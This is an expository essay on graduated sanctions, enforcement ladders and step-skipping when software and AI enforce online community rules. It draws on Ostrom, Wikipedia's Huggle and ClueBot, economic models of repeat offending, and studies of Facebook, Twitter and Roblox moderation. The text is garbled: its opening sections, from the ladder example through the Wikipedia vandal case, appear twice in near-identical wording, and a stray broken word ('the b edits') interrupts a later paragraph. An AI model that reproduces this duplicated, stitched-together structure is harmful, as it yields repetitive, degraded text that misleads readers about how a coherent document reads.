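# Graduated sanctions and step-skipping when AI systems enforce community rules

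## What an enforcement ladder is and how AI systems came to apply it

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start light and grow heavier with repeated or more serious violations. Many online communities set them out as an enforcement ladder, an ordered list of penalties, called rungs, that runs from a warning through temporary suspensions to a permanent ban. Human moderators used to apply these ladders by hand. Software now does much of this work. It finds violations, grades how serious they are, and in some systems also picks the penalty.

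In an invented example, a hobby forum's enforcement ladder has four rungs: a warning, a one-day suspension, a thirty-day suspension and a permanent ban. Ana calls another member an idiot, and a moderator decides that the post breaks the rule against insults. This decision, the violation finding, does not settle what should happen to Ana. The moderator then assigns a severity grade, which rates the harm as low, moderate, high or critical. Ana's post is graded low, so she gets a warning and a strike, a recorded violation that counts toward the next rung. A week later she insults someone again. The finding and the grade are the same, but the earlier strike moves her up to the one-day suspension. Ben, who has never broken a rule, tells another member that he has her address and will be there on Friday with a knife. The moderator grades the threat critical and bans him immediately, without a warning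 or suspension first, which is called step-skipping.

So a designer could write the penalty as a function of two inputs, penalty = f(grade, strikes). For Ana, f(low, 0) is a warning and f(low, 1) is a one-day suspension. For Ben, f(critical, 0) is already the ban. The penalty is still wrong if the violation finding was wrong, say because Ben was quoting a film that both of them had just watched. *Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2021), a study of permanent bans in an online game community, describes moderation as an imitation of legal process in which someone flags the behavior, the moderation system adjudicates, and punishment comes only after a conviction. Separating the finding from the penalty matters more once software does both, because if a program's only output is "ban", a reviewer can't tell whether it misclassified the post or classified it correctly and applied too harsh a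 penalty.

### Ostrom's villages

The phrase "graduated sanctions" comes from Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined places where people had managed shared resources for generations without control by a state or a private owner, including mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Economists had long expected that, without such control, people who shared a pasture, a fishing ground or an irrigation canal would ruin it by overuse. Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted, and the fifth was graduated sanctions.

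She was struck by how small the first penalties were. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone on the common land out of season might settle the matter for cash and some sake. Heavier penalties existed, up to ostracism and banishment, but first offenders rarely faced them. Other users, or officials who answered to the users, imposed the penalties.

Ostrom's explanation was that most people in these places followed the rules more or less willingly, as long as they believed their neighbors did too. The offender learns from a token fine that somebody is watching, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. A crushing fine on a normally reliable farmer who took extra water in a desperate year could turn him against the whole arrangement. On this account, the first penalty works mainly by informing people, and what it costs the offender hardly matters.

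Her principle ties the penalty to the seriousness and context of the offense as well as to repetition, so graduated sanctions allowed step-skipping from the start. For example, a village need not begin at the bottom rung with a man who has wrecked the dam.

Other features of these communities supported the light first penalty, though. Everyone knew who held rights to the resource, and most users had a say in changing the rules. Disputes went to a cheap, local forum, and whoever set the fine usually knew the offender and his circumstances that year. Ostrom's evidence comes from comparing cases, and the failed or fragile institutions she studied tended to lack several principles at once, so it can't show how much the graduated penalties contributed by themselves.

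### From villages to websites

Sara Kiesler, Robert Kraut, Paul Resnick and Aniket Kittur applied the idea to online communities in a chapter of *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), a book that condenses social science into short "design claims". One claim is that graduated sanctions make punishment more legitimate and therefore more effective. A newcomer may not know the rule, so a private explanation is a sensible first response. If a ban comes later, the offender and the onlookers can see that milder steps failed.

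The chapter also claims that consistent criteria, a chance to argue one's case and a route of appeal all add to legitimacy, and that bans limit the damage only if the offender can't easily return under a new name. Some of its advice applies before any sanction. *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, a set of course slides on Kraut and Resnick's book, lists the claim that reminders at the point of action reduce offenses, but also that prominently displayed guidelines may suggest to readers that people don't always follow them.

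These are hypotheses, mostly borrowed from research in other settings. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) fairly describe the chapter by Kiesler and her co-authors as having "theorized" how clear norms, rewards and sanctions may lead users to comply voluntarily.

A large platform has only some of the features of Ostrom's setting. It has penalties of different weights and can monitor far more closely than any village could, but most of the rest is missing. Membership has no firm boundary because a new account takes a minute to open. Company staff write the rules, and the moderators, human or automated, answer to the company and not to the members. Moderators typically see a post and a record, without knowing whether the person behind them is having a terrible week. A platform can copy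 the list of penalties much more easily than it can reproduce the local knowledge that told a village guard when to go easy.

Some platforms recover a little of it by leaving the daily work to volunteer moderators in smaller communities. Reddit does this, and it also penalizes whole communities. Its "quarantine", a step short of a ban, puts a warning screen in front of a community and removes it from search results. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two large quarantined communities and found that the number of new users joining fell by 79.5% in one and 58% in the other, while existing members' racist and misogynistic language hardly changed.

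### How Wikipedia blocked one vandal

Wikipedia is closer to Ostrom's villages than most big sites are, because its volunteers both write and enforce the rules. But its boundary problem was severe. In the 2000s anyone could edit without an account, and other editors saw only that person's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Working Within Wikipedia* (Geiger, 2009) attributed 80% to 95% of all vandalism to these anonymous users. Many editors strongly opposed shutting anonymous people out. As a compromise, administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, temporarily blocked addresses that broke the rules persistently and knowingly, making 500 to 1,000 such blocks a day.

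Wikipedians used a ladder of four warnings to establish that a user had broken the rules "knowingly". Each warning was a ready-made message, with a code for its level, on the user's talk page, a public page attached to every account or IP address. Most of the programs that volunteers used against vandals raised the level automatically, so a level-three warning followed a level-two warning. A block required another violation after the fourth warning.

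Geiger and Ribes (2010), in *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*, followed one such case from beginning to end. They used what they called trace ethnography, reconstructing people's actions from the records those people and their software left behind. Lisle (2020), in a class review of the paper, reports that the vandal made 20 false edits in an hour and that only four people were involved in stopping it. Abraham (2020), in another review from the same class, reports that the volunteers identified the vandal, issued warnings and imposed the block within 15 minutes, without explicit coordination.

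The central tool was Huggle, a program that showed volunteers a queue of new edits and let them undo an edit and warn its author with one click. According to extracts from the paper in Vaseva's research notes, *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"*, the queue moved edits up if they deleted a lot of text. It also ranked anonymous editors as more suspicious than registered ones, ranked people whose edits other Huggle users had undone higher still, and put anyone with a warning on their talk page at the top.

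One of the vandal's edits removed a large amount of content from an article. The address already had a first-level warning, so the edit appeared in many volunteers' queues at once, with a green "1" beside the article's name. A volunteer who had never encountered the vandal could see that someone else had already warned them.

As the warnings accumulated, a volunteer reported the address on the page where administrators look for vandals to block. Huggle supplied the evidence, three edits that the earlier warnings had marked as vandalism. The vandal continued, but the address already had four warnings and an open report, so Huggle could only add the latest incident to that report when the volunteer using it lacked administrator's powers. Later, while an administrator was using Huggle, the software found the open report and displayed a prompt offering a temporary block. Once the block was in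 place, a bot named HBC AIV helperbot7 removed another volunteer's obsolete report.

Each volunteer in this sequence judged an edit or two without studying the vandal's whole history, and their judgments accumulated on the talk page. Geiger and Ribes write that the work of many people was "compressed into a single number", which both humans and programs could read, and they describe the page as more of a database for vandal fighters than a place to talk with the editor. O'Reilly's *Issuing Warnings*, a how-to guide for Wikipedia editors, advises checking the talk page for earlier warnings and then checking its history, because users may delete warnings. Deleted warnings stay visible in the history, and deleting them counts as proof that the user has read them. The guide describes a series of warnings as a documented case for blocking. It treats any improvement in the user's behavior as a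 bonus and tells editors "don't hold your breath". Ostrom's village guard, by contrast, imposed a small fine that was supposed to bring the offender back into line.

The software also made the custom stricter. According to Geiger and Ribes, administrators would "generally" not block anyone who had fewer than four warnings, which leaves room for exceptions. In Geiger's account, the vandal-fighting programs made no exceptions and did not file a report until the user had violated a level-four warning. A volunteer could still write to an administrator by hand, but Geiger and Ribes observed of these tools in general that departing from the script took inventiveness and time. They called it "narrow and dangerous" to treat the tools as mere force multipliers. I think this case supports them, because the queue determined whose edits people looked at, and a first warning, right or wrong, guaranteed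 that they would look harder at that user's next edit.

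## What an enforcement ladder is and how AI systems came to apply it

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start light and get heavier with repeated or more serious violations. Many online communities set them out as an enforcement ladder, an ordered list of penalties, or rungs, that runs from a warning through temporary suspensions to a permanent ban. Human moderators used to apply these ladders themselves. Software now does much of this work by detecting violations, grading their severity, and in some systems choosing the penalty too.

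In an invented example, a hobby forum has an enforcement ladder with four rungs: a warning, a one-day suspension, a thirty-day suspension and a permanent ban. Ana calls another member an idiot, and a moderator decides that the post breaks the forum's rule against insults. This decision, called the violation finding, doesn't settle what should happen to Ana. The moderator then assigns a severity grade, which rates the harm as low, moderate, high or critical, and picks low. Ana gets a warning and a strike on her record, meaning a violation that counts toward the next rung. A week later she insults someone again. The finding and the grade are the same, but because of the strike she gets a one-day suspension. Meanwhile Ben, who has never broken a rule, tells another member that he has her address and will be there on Friday with a knife. The moderator grades the threat critical and bans him without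 a warning or a suspension first, which is called step-skipping.

So the penalty has two inputs, and a designer could write it as penalty = f(grade, strikes). For Ana, f(low, 0) is a warning and f(low, 1) is a one-day suspension. For Ben, f(critical, 0) is already the ban. The formula doesn't help if the finding of a violation was wrong, for example because Ben was quoting a film that both of them had just watched. *Punishment and Its Discontents* (Kou, 2021), a study of permanent bans in an online game community, describes moderation as an imitation of legal process in which someone flags the behavior, the moderation system adjudicates, and punishment comes only after a conviction. Separating adjudication from punishment matters more once software does both, because if a program's only output is "ban", a reviewer can't tell whether it misread the post or read it correctly and chose too harsh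 a penalty.

### Ostrom's villages

The principle of graduated sanctions became famous through the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined places where people had managed a shared resource for generations without control by a state or a private owner, including mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Economists had long expected people who share a pasture, a fishing ground or an irrigation canal to ruin it by overuse without such control. Graduated sanctions were the fifth of eight design principles she drew from the arrangements that lasted.

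She was struck by how small the first penalties were. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone on the common land out of season might settle the matter for cash and some sake. Heavier penalties went up to ostracism and banishment, but first offenders rarely received them. Other users, or officials who answered to the users, imposed the penalties.

Ostrom argued that most people in these places followed the rules more or less willingly, as long as they believed their neighbors did too. When someone gets a token fine, the offender learns that somebody is watching, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. A crushing fine on a normally reliable farmer who took extra water in a desperate year could turn him against the whole arrangement. On this account, the first penalty works mainly by informing people, and its cost to the offender hardly matters.

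Her principle also ties the penalty to the seriousness and context of the offense. It does not require a village to start at the bottom rung with a man who has wrecked the dam, so step-skipping was compatible with graduated sanctions from the start.

The light first penalty was only one part of how these institutions worked, though. Everyone knew who held rights to the resource, and most users had a say in changing the rules. Disputes went to a cheap, local forum, and whoever set the fine usually knew the offender and what kind of year he was having. Ostrom's evidence comes from comparing cases, and her failed or fragile institutions tended to lack several principles at once, so the comparison can't isolate how much the graduated penalties contributed.

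### From villages to websites

Sara Kiesler, Robert Kraut, Paul Resnick and Aniket Kittur applied the idea online in a chapter of *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), a book that condenses social science into short "design claims". They claim that graduated sanctions make punishment more legitimate and therefore more effective. A newcomer may not know the rule, so a private explanation is a sensible first response. If a ban comes later, the offender and onlookers can see that milder steps failed.

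According to the chapter, consistent criteria, a chance to argue one's case and a route of appeal all add to legitimacy, and bans limit the damage only if the offender can't easily return under a new name. Some of the advice concerns what to do before any sanction applies. *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*, a set of course slides on Kraut and Resnick's work, includes the claim that reminders at the point of action reduce offenses, but also that prominently displayed guidelines may suggest to readers that people don't always follow them.

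These are hypotheses, mostly borrowed from research in other settings. In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) rightly write that Kiesler and her co-authors "theorized" how clear norms, rewards and sanctions may lead users to comply voluntarily.

Like the communities Ostrom studied, a large platform has penalties of different weights, and it can monitor far more closely than any village could. It lacks most of the other features of those communities. Membership has no firm boundary, since a new account takes a minute to open. Company staff write the rules, and the moderators, human or automated, answer to the company rather than the members. Moderators typically see only a post and a record, and don't know whether the person behind them is going through a hard time. A platform can easily copy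 the list of penalties, but the local knowledge a village guard used to decide when to be lenient is much harder to reproduce.

Some platforms, such as Reddit, leave daily moderation to smaller communities. Reddit also penalizes whole communities. One penalty, a step short of a ban, is the "quarantine", which puts a warning screen in front of a community and removes it from search results. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two large quarantined communities and found that 79.5% fewer new users arrived in one and 58% fewer in the other, while the levels of misogynistic and racist language hardly changed.

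### How Wikipedia blocked one vandal

Wikipedia is closer to Ostrom's villages than most big sites are, since its volunteers write most of the rules and enforce them. But its boundary problem was acute. In the 2000s anyone could edit without an account, and other editors saw only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Geiger (2009), in *Working Within Wikipedia*, attributed 80% to 95% of all vandalism to these anonymous users. Shutting them out met strong resistance, so administrators, volunteers with extra powers, instead temporarily blocked the addresses of users who persistently and knowingly broke the rules. They made 500 to 1,000 of these blocks a day.

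Wikipedians used a ladder of four warnings to establish that a user had acted "knowingly". Each warning was a ready-made message, marked with a code for its level, on the user's talk page, a public page attached to every account or IP address. Most of the programs that volunteers used against vandals raised the level automatically, so if the last warning was level two, the next was level three. A block required another violation after the fourth warning.

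Geiger and Ribes (2010) followed one such case in *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*. They reconstructed what people did from the records those people and their software left behind, a method they called trace ethnography. Lisle (2020), in a class review of the paper, says the vandal made 20 false edits in an hour and only four people were involved in stopping it. Abraham (2020), in another class review, says it took 15 minutes to go from identification through warnings to the block, with no explicit coordination among the volunteers.

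The central tool was Huggle, a program that showed volunteers a queue of recent edits and let them undo an edit and warn its author with one click. According to extracts from the paper in Vaseva's research notes, *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"*, the queue moved up edits that deleted a lot of text. It ranked anonymous editors as more suspicious than registered ones, ranked people whose edits several tool users had undone higher still, and put anyone with a warning on their talk page at the top.

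One of the vandal's edits removed a large amount of content from an article. The vandal's address already had a first-level warning, so the edit appeared in many volunteers' queues with a green "1" beside the article's name. A volunteer who had never come across this person could see from the number that somebody else had already caught them.

As the warnings mounted, a volunteer reported the address on the page where administrators look for vandals to block. Huggle added three edits to the report that earlier warnings had marked as vandalism. When the vandal continued, the address already had four warnings and an open report, so Huggle could only add the latest incident to that report for a volunteer without administrator's powers. When an administrator using Huggle came across the vandal, the software detected the open report and displayed a prompt offering a temporary block. A bot named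 HBC AIV helperbot7 removed a report that had become obsolete.

Each volunteer judged particular edits, and the judgments accumulated on the talk page, so no single volunteer had to study the vandal's whole history. In a passage that Vaseva copied out, the paper describes the work of many vandal fighters as "compressed into a single number" that both people and programs could see. The page had become more of a database for vandal fighters than a place to talk with the editor.

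Wikipedia talk pages also kept a durable record of warnings. O'Reilly's *Issuing Warnings*, a how-to guide for Wikipedia editors, advises checking a user's talk page for earlier warnings and then checking its history, because users may delete warnings. Deletion counts as confirmation that the user has read them, and the old versions stay visible. The guide treats the warnings as a documented case for blocking. It would welcome a change in the user's behavior first, "but don't hold your breath". Ostrom's village guard, by contrast, imposed a small fine that was meant to bring the offender back into line.

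The software also made the custom stricter. According to the paper, administrators would "generally" not block anyone who had fewer than four warnings, which leaves room for exceptions. The vandal-fighting programs that Geiger described never filed a report until the user had violated a level-four warning. A volunteer could still bypass the program, but Geiger and Ribes observed that departing from the standard procedure took inventiveness and time. They rejected the view that such tools only help human editors do more of the same work, and the case supports them, because the queue influenced which edits people looked at and a first warning, deserved or not, drew more scrutiny to the user's next edit.

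By then, according to Geiger's chapter in Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), bots made about half of all edits to the reporting page, and volunteers using semi-automated tools made another 30%. Some of the b
 edits were housekeeping, such as clearing out old reports, so the figure overstates how often bots reported someone. De Laat (2015) points out in *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* that administrators gave the more powerful tools only to trusted users, which created a new layer of hierarchy.

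### Three kinds of automated enforcer

The simplest automated enforcers apply fixed rules and counters. Wikipedia forbids an editor to reverse other people's edits to an article more than three times in 24 hours, and a program called 3RRBot scanned for violations and reported them to administrators. A counter can consistently detect when a number passes a limit, but not whether the person had a good reason. The Signpost's *Anti-vandal tools* (2005) describes such an error by a bot that blocked accounts for moving pages too fast. The bot caught several of a notorious vandal's accounts, but it also blocked at least one legitimate user who was reversing page moves, so the limit was raised.

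A bot that enforces a rule without exception can cause trouble even when it applies the rule correctly. In December 2006, HagermanBot began adding signatures to comments that people had left unsigned. Volunteers had long enforced this norm, but only occasionally. Editors objected when the bot enforced it on everyone immediately, and the dispute ended with a way to opt out. In a chapter in Lovink and Tkacz, Geiger borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's comparison between a police officer and a speed bump, which slows an ambulance as well as a reckless teenager.

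Trained classifiers came next. Wikipedia's first ClueBot had looked for hand-written signs of vandalism, including obscenity, patent nonsense and mass removal of text, according to Jude (2020), a class review of *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia*. That approach caught only about 5% to 10% of vandalism and produced quite a few false positives, meaning findings against people who broke no rule, according to *User:ClueBot NG*, the Wikipedia page for its successor. ClueBot NG instead learned from a large set of edits labeled as constructive or vandalism.

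A classifier of this kind typically scores each new edit by how closely it resembles past violations, including ones that no hand-written rule describes, and the program acts when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold spares more innocent people but misses more vandals. People still have to choose the threshold and the penalty, and a new rule usually requires new labeled examples. *ORES* (2019), a paper about opening up machine learning on Wikipedia, observes that expert engineers have generally led discussions of how quality control should work.

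In return, the community got mostly speed. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that the time to undo bad edits almost doubled when ClueBot NG was down, though other editors and tools did eventually undo them.

Language models, the most recent kind, can take the community's written rules as input along with the post and the surrounding conversation. They can apply a rule that someone rewrote this morning, distinguish a quoted threat from a real one when the context shows the difference, and propose a severity grade with reasons. They can't establish facts that nobody gave them, such as whether Ben really has the address, or settle what the community wants when its rules conflict or don't cover the case.

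## Whether rising penalties are justified and whether they work

A community that uses a language model to enforce its rules still has to decide whether a second violation should carry a heavier penalty than the first. If Ana's second insult hurts its target no more than her first did, the harm alone doesn't explain why she gets a suspension this time instead of another warning. The main arguments for the heavier penalty concern what her record shows about her, whether it suggests her violations were accidental, and what she deserves. These arguments support rather different ways of increasing penalties, and some economists have described conditions under which penalties should stay the same or even fall with repeated violations.

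### Arguments for punishing repetition

Repeated violations are evidence that a member is a persistent offender. Suppose 500 of a forum's 10,000 members (5%) are persistent offenders, each with a 50% chance of breaking a rule in a given month, and the other 9,500 are ordinary members, each with a 10% chance. In the first month, about 250 persistent offenders and 950 ordinary members break a rule, so only 21% of the violators are persistent offenders. With each further month, the group of members who have broken a rule every month keeps about half of its persistent offenders but only a tenth of its ordinary members.

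| Successive months with a violation | Persistent offenders | Ordinary members | Chance that a member of this group is a persistent offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 950 | 21% |
| 2 | 125 | 95 | 57% |
| 3 | 63 | 10 | 87% |
| 4 | 31 | 1 | 97% |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in. The odds start at 5 to 95, and each month with a violation multiplies them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each clean month multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, so about three clean months offset one month with a violation.

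If a forum with 500 persistent offenders banned people at the first violation, it would remove 250 of those offenders but also lose 950 ordinary members. If it waited for three bad months in a row, it would lose only about 10 ordinary members, but it would remove just 63 of the offenders.

Real records show a similar pattern. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) examines users of the gaming platform Roblox who had just received a one-hour suspension. Within the study period of up to 26 days, 12.8% of users with no earlier violations broke a rule again, compared with 20.9% of those with one to four earlier violations and 41.5% of those with five or more.

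The argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that every ordinary member has the same 10% chance, when someone who posts all day has many more opportunities to break a rule. If ordinary but very active members had a 30% chance in a month, the probability that someone with three bad months in a row is a persistent offender would be only 20%, not 87%. Second, a prediction that someone will reoffend is a reason to remove or watch them, but not obviously a reason to suspend them for three days rather than one, unless the longer suspension changes what they do afterwards.

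A separate reason for leniency toward people with good records is that some violations are accidents. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Monika Bickert, then in charge of content policy at Meta, gives the example of someone who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" to a friend he is taking out to dinner. *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) studies the same problem using a tax authority that finds unreported income but can't tell evasion from an oversight. Letting everyone off would encourage cheating, but punishing everyone would mean punishing honest people for mistakes.

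When the same person files a return every year, the authority can use the record, because honest people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. In Rubinstein's solution, the authority punishes only when the share of years with errors exceeds the rate of honest mistakes by some margin, which can shrink as the record gets longer.

On the invented forum, ordinary members' 10% monthly violation rate could be the rate of accidental violations. If moderators reserve the heavy penalty for people with violations in at least four of the last twelve months, fewer than 3% of ordinary members will qualify in a given year, compared with about 93% of persistent offenders. With three years of records, moderators can lower the limit from 33% of months to 22% (eight of 36) and give ordinary members about the same protection.

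Rubinstein's accidents are real violations that nobody intended, whereas in a false positive the user broke no rule. The same arithmetic protects users from false positives if these occur at random, but they may not, because a classifier that misreads one person's slang will probably misread it again.

The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch defended lighter penalties for early offenses on the basis of what people deserve. He argued that anyone can have a lapse, so a person who otherwise respects the rules deserves less than the full penalty the first time. This excuse weakens with each repetition until the offender deserves the full penalty for the offense, but never more, however often he repeats it. Some platforms let users erase a first strike by completing a short training, which fits the idea of tolerating a lapse.

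These arguments lead to different conclusions about someone like Ana if she insults people every month for a year. Her record makes it almost certain that she is a persistent offender, which gives the forum a reason to ban her even though each insult was minor. For von Hirsch, the twelfth minor insult still deserves only the penalty for a minor insult. A designer who wants a ladder to end in a permanent ban for petty violations therefore has to rely on prediction, or on the claim that membership is conditional and exclusion isn't really a punishment. Neither argument gives much support to permanently banning someone for missing tags or badly formatted titles.

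### Models in which penalties should not rise

In the standard economic model, which FindLaw sets out, an enforcement authority chooses the probability of detection and the level and form of sanctions to maximize social welfare. If a violation does 10 units of harm and moderators catch half of all violations, a penalty of 20 makes the violator face the full harm on average. A second violation with the same harm and the same chance of detection gets the same penalty, so justifying rising penalties requires a further assumption.

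A. Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld (1991) added differences in what people gain from offending. In their model, a person can offend at most twice. Under some assumptions about the gains, the second fine should be higher, because offending again after a fine can reveal a strong taste for something that society gives no weight to. Under other assumptions, it should be the same or lower. The result therefore depends on what repeat offending reveals. Online, a member who keeps harassing people after a suspension has shown he enjoys something the community wants to discourage, but one who keeps posting borderline satire may be producing something that many others value.

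In Winand Emons's (2003) model, the first penalty should be the heaviest. Offenders have limited wealth, so money taken for a first offense can't be used to deter a second. The authority wants to deter everyone while catching as few people as possible. For example, a person might have 100 to lose and gain 10 from each of two possible offenses. With fines of 20 and then 80, the authority must catch half of all offenses to make a first offense unprofitable. With two fines of 50, it must catch a fifth. If it takes all 100 the first time, catching about one in nine is enough, even though the person can then offend again without losing anything more. A heavy first fine works better because everyone who considers offending faces it, while only people already caught face the second.

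A platform's power over a user is limited in much the same way, since a permanent ban can take only what the account is worth. But Emons assumes that the authority recognizes repeat offenders. A banned user who can open another account in a minute loses only that minute and any followers or purchases he can't replace, and he returns with a clean record and a fresh set of warnings. The harsher penalties for repeat violations therefore barely affect him. That favors placing some of the burden at the start, for example by limiting what new accounts can do.

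Emons's model assumes that offenders know the rules and weigh the consequences, and that the authority never punishes an innocent person. Those assumptions fit a spammer reasonably well, but not a newcomer who hasn't read the rules or a user whose joke a classifier misread, so the model doesn't support banning newcomers for a first insult. Detection is also much cheaper for software than for police, so a platform has less need to save money on it by making first penalties severe.

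In another objection, the legal scholar David Dana (2001) pointed out that authorities often watch known offenders more closely. If a second violation is more likely to be caught, the same penalty already deters it more strongly, which weakens the case for a heavier one. Wikipedia's Huggle applied this kind of extra scrutiny by moving a user's later edits to the top of the queue after a single warning.

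### Warnings and deletions on Facebook

Much of the evidence platforms offer doesn't show whether heavier penalties change behavior, which is a separate question from whether they are justified. According to Bickert, Meta found that nearly 80% of users with a low number of strikes did not violate its policies again in the next 60 days. She concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. Meta changed its penalties at the same time, so that restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation.

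The figure has no comparison group. On the invented forum, an ordinary member has an 81% chance of going two months without a violation (0.9 × 0.9) even if penalties have no effect. Some of Meta's users may also have posted less or left, and others may have broken a rule without being caught. To measure the warning's effect, Meta would need to know how often similar users reoffended without one.

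Blocking someone from posting for a long time limits the evidence a platform can gather about what kind of user he is. Meta's old system often blocked people for 30 days, and Bickert writes that these blocks made it harder to spot trends in violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, found a comparison group without running an experiment. They analyzed 412 million comments that adult users in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers who kept the default settings. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the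 user.

A comment just above the higher threshold is nearly identical to one just below it, so any jump in the users' later behavior at that point is probably an effect of the deletion. This method is called regression discontinuity. The design was "fuzzy" because Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold after users reported them, and other systems prevented the deletion of some above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the jump in later behavior by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion prevents 0.06/0.5, or 0.12, violations.

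The researchers measured later rule-breaking by counting how often Facebook hid or deleted the user's subsequent comments. For first offenders, who received only a warning with the deletion, this number fell by 0.117 in the first week. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 in that week, so the reduction was about half. Over 28 days the number fell by 0.192. First offenders also posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but that effect faded and was no longer clear after three weeks. These users seem to have resumed commenting but with a lower rate of violations.

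Repeat offenders, people with one recent violation, also lost the ability to post for 24 hours. Over 28 days their later interventions fell by 0.28. The difference between 0.192 and 0.28 doesn't isolate the effect of the suspension, because Facebook suspended every repeat offender and nobody in the other group. The effect of the suspension is therefore mixed up with the effect of having a record. Repeat offenders probably had more violations to cut in the first place.

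The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether the reduction differed between first and repeat offenders. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.092 to 0.291 for first offenders and from 0.078 to 0.48 for repeat offenders. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the data are consistent with the suspension adding as much as 0.31 to the reduction or subtracting as much as 0.14. In the first week, the reduction was slightly smaller for repeat offenders, at 0.107. The researchers sensibly excluded the day of the suspension, since users who can't post can't break the rules, but the figures therefore omit any protection that day gave other people.

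In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also reduced later interventions against other participants by 0.88 on average. This benefit comes from removing the comment early, so it doesn't require the heavier penalty.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its author at either level of record. Grüning (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, got a similar result from two randomized trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor. One filter cut views of offensive comments by 12%, and the later trial's manipulation was much stronger, at 95%, but neither changed how much people visited, read or posted. These results fit Ostrom's account of the village fine, which worked because the offender learned from it that somebody was watching. A penalty that the user may never notice can still protect readers, but it is a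 poor choice for a step meant to teach the user something.

The Facebook estimates apply only to comments near the thresholds, in one country and under one rule. They also compare deletion with hiding rather than with no action, because comments just below the deletion threshold were normally hidden. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that this could make deletion look less effective than it is. The estimates are still good evidence that deletion with a warning reduces later violations, but they don't show how much a suspension adds.

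### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested whether threatening a heavier penalty works. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 tweets containing words from a dictionary of hateful language and identified 5,754 recently created accounts that had posted them. They expected Twitter to suspend some of these accounts, so they saved their follower lists in advance. Over the next two weeks Twitter suspended 59 of the accounts.

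The experiment involved 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users. Each follower had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets over a month. The researchers randomly assigned each follower to a control group or to receive one of six public warnings that someone they followed had been suspended for hateful language and that the same could happen to them. The warnings differed in how serious a suspension sounded, how credible the threat was and how legitimate the sender seemed.

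In the week after people got a warning, their share of hateful tweets was lower by 0.007, from an average of about 0.07 before the experiment, a 10% reduction. The versions designed to sound legitimate did best, but the differences between versions were too small to show much about which worked best. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) quotes Yildirim as saying the impact is temporary.

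The warning was randomly assigned, so it very likely caused the reduction. But it wasn't the first step in a series of rising penalties, because the researchers sent it from their own account with about 100 followers, Twitter imposed no strike, and nobody told the recipient which tweet was the problem. Yildirim and colleagues suspect that an official warning would do more, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Of the 4,327 followers in the sample, 1,889 came from one suspended user, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The study measured the outcome by counting words from a dictionary, so quoting a slur to complain about it counted the same as using it.

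The experiment does support making the next penalty visible. These users could already see that Twitter suspended people, but many probably hadn't noticed that it had suspended someone they followed.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox

Two experiments on Roblox come much closer to testing the effect of a heavier penalty, because users with the same recent record received suspensions of different lengths. Gleason and colleagues ran both for 26 days in July and August 2024. In the first, 511,304 users with their first violation in a month were randomly given a suspension of either one hour or one day. The second compared one-day and three-day suspensions among 262,745 users with their second violation in a month. Roblox excluded extremely serious violations and children under 13.

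| | Shorter suspension | Longer suspension | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in a month: one hour or one day | 27.0% reoffended | 25.2% reoffended | −6.7% |
| Second violation in a month: one day or three days | 47.2% reoffended | 43.4% reoffended | −8.1% |

Longer suspensions reduced reoffending modestly. Roblox had to suspend about 55 first-time violators for a day instead of an hour to prevent one of them from reoffending during the study. For the three-day suspension, the number was about 26.

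Part of the effect came from keeping people out rather than changing their minds. The researchers counted reoffending from the start of the suspension, and the difference was largest while only the longer suspension was still running. Reoffending in that period was 33% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second, whereas an effective lockout would have prevented all of it. The researchers conclude that suspended users probably switched to other accounts, which they could see because Roblox groups accounts it believes belong to one person. This is the same problem with new accounts that appears in the economic models, and here it removed most of the penalty's immediate effect.

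The effect then shrank. Three weeks after the start, 38.6% of users suspended for an hour had reoffended, compared with 37.4% of those suspended for a day. The gap had narrowed from 1.9 percentage points after one week to 1.2. In the second experiment it fell from 4.7 to 2.9 points. Since these are running totals, the shrinking gap suggests that some people had only postponed their next violation. The remaining gap was statistically significant in both experiments.

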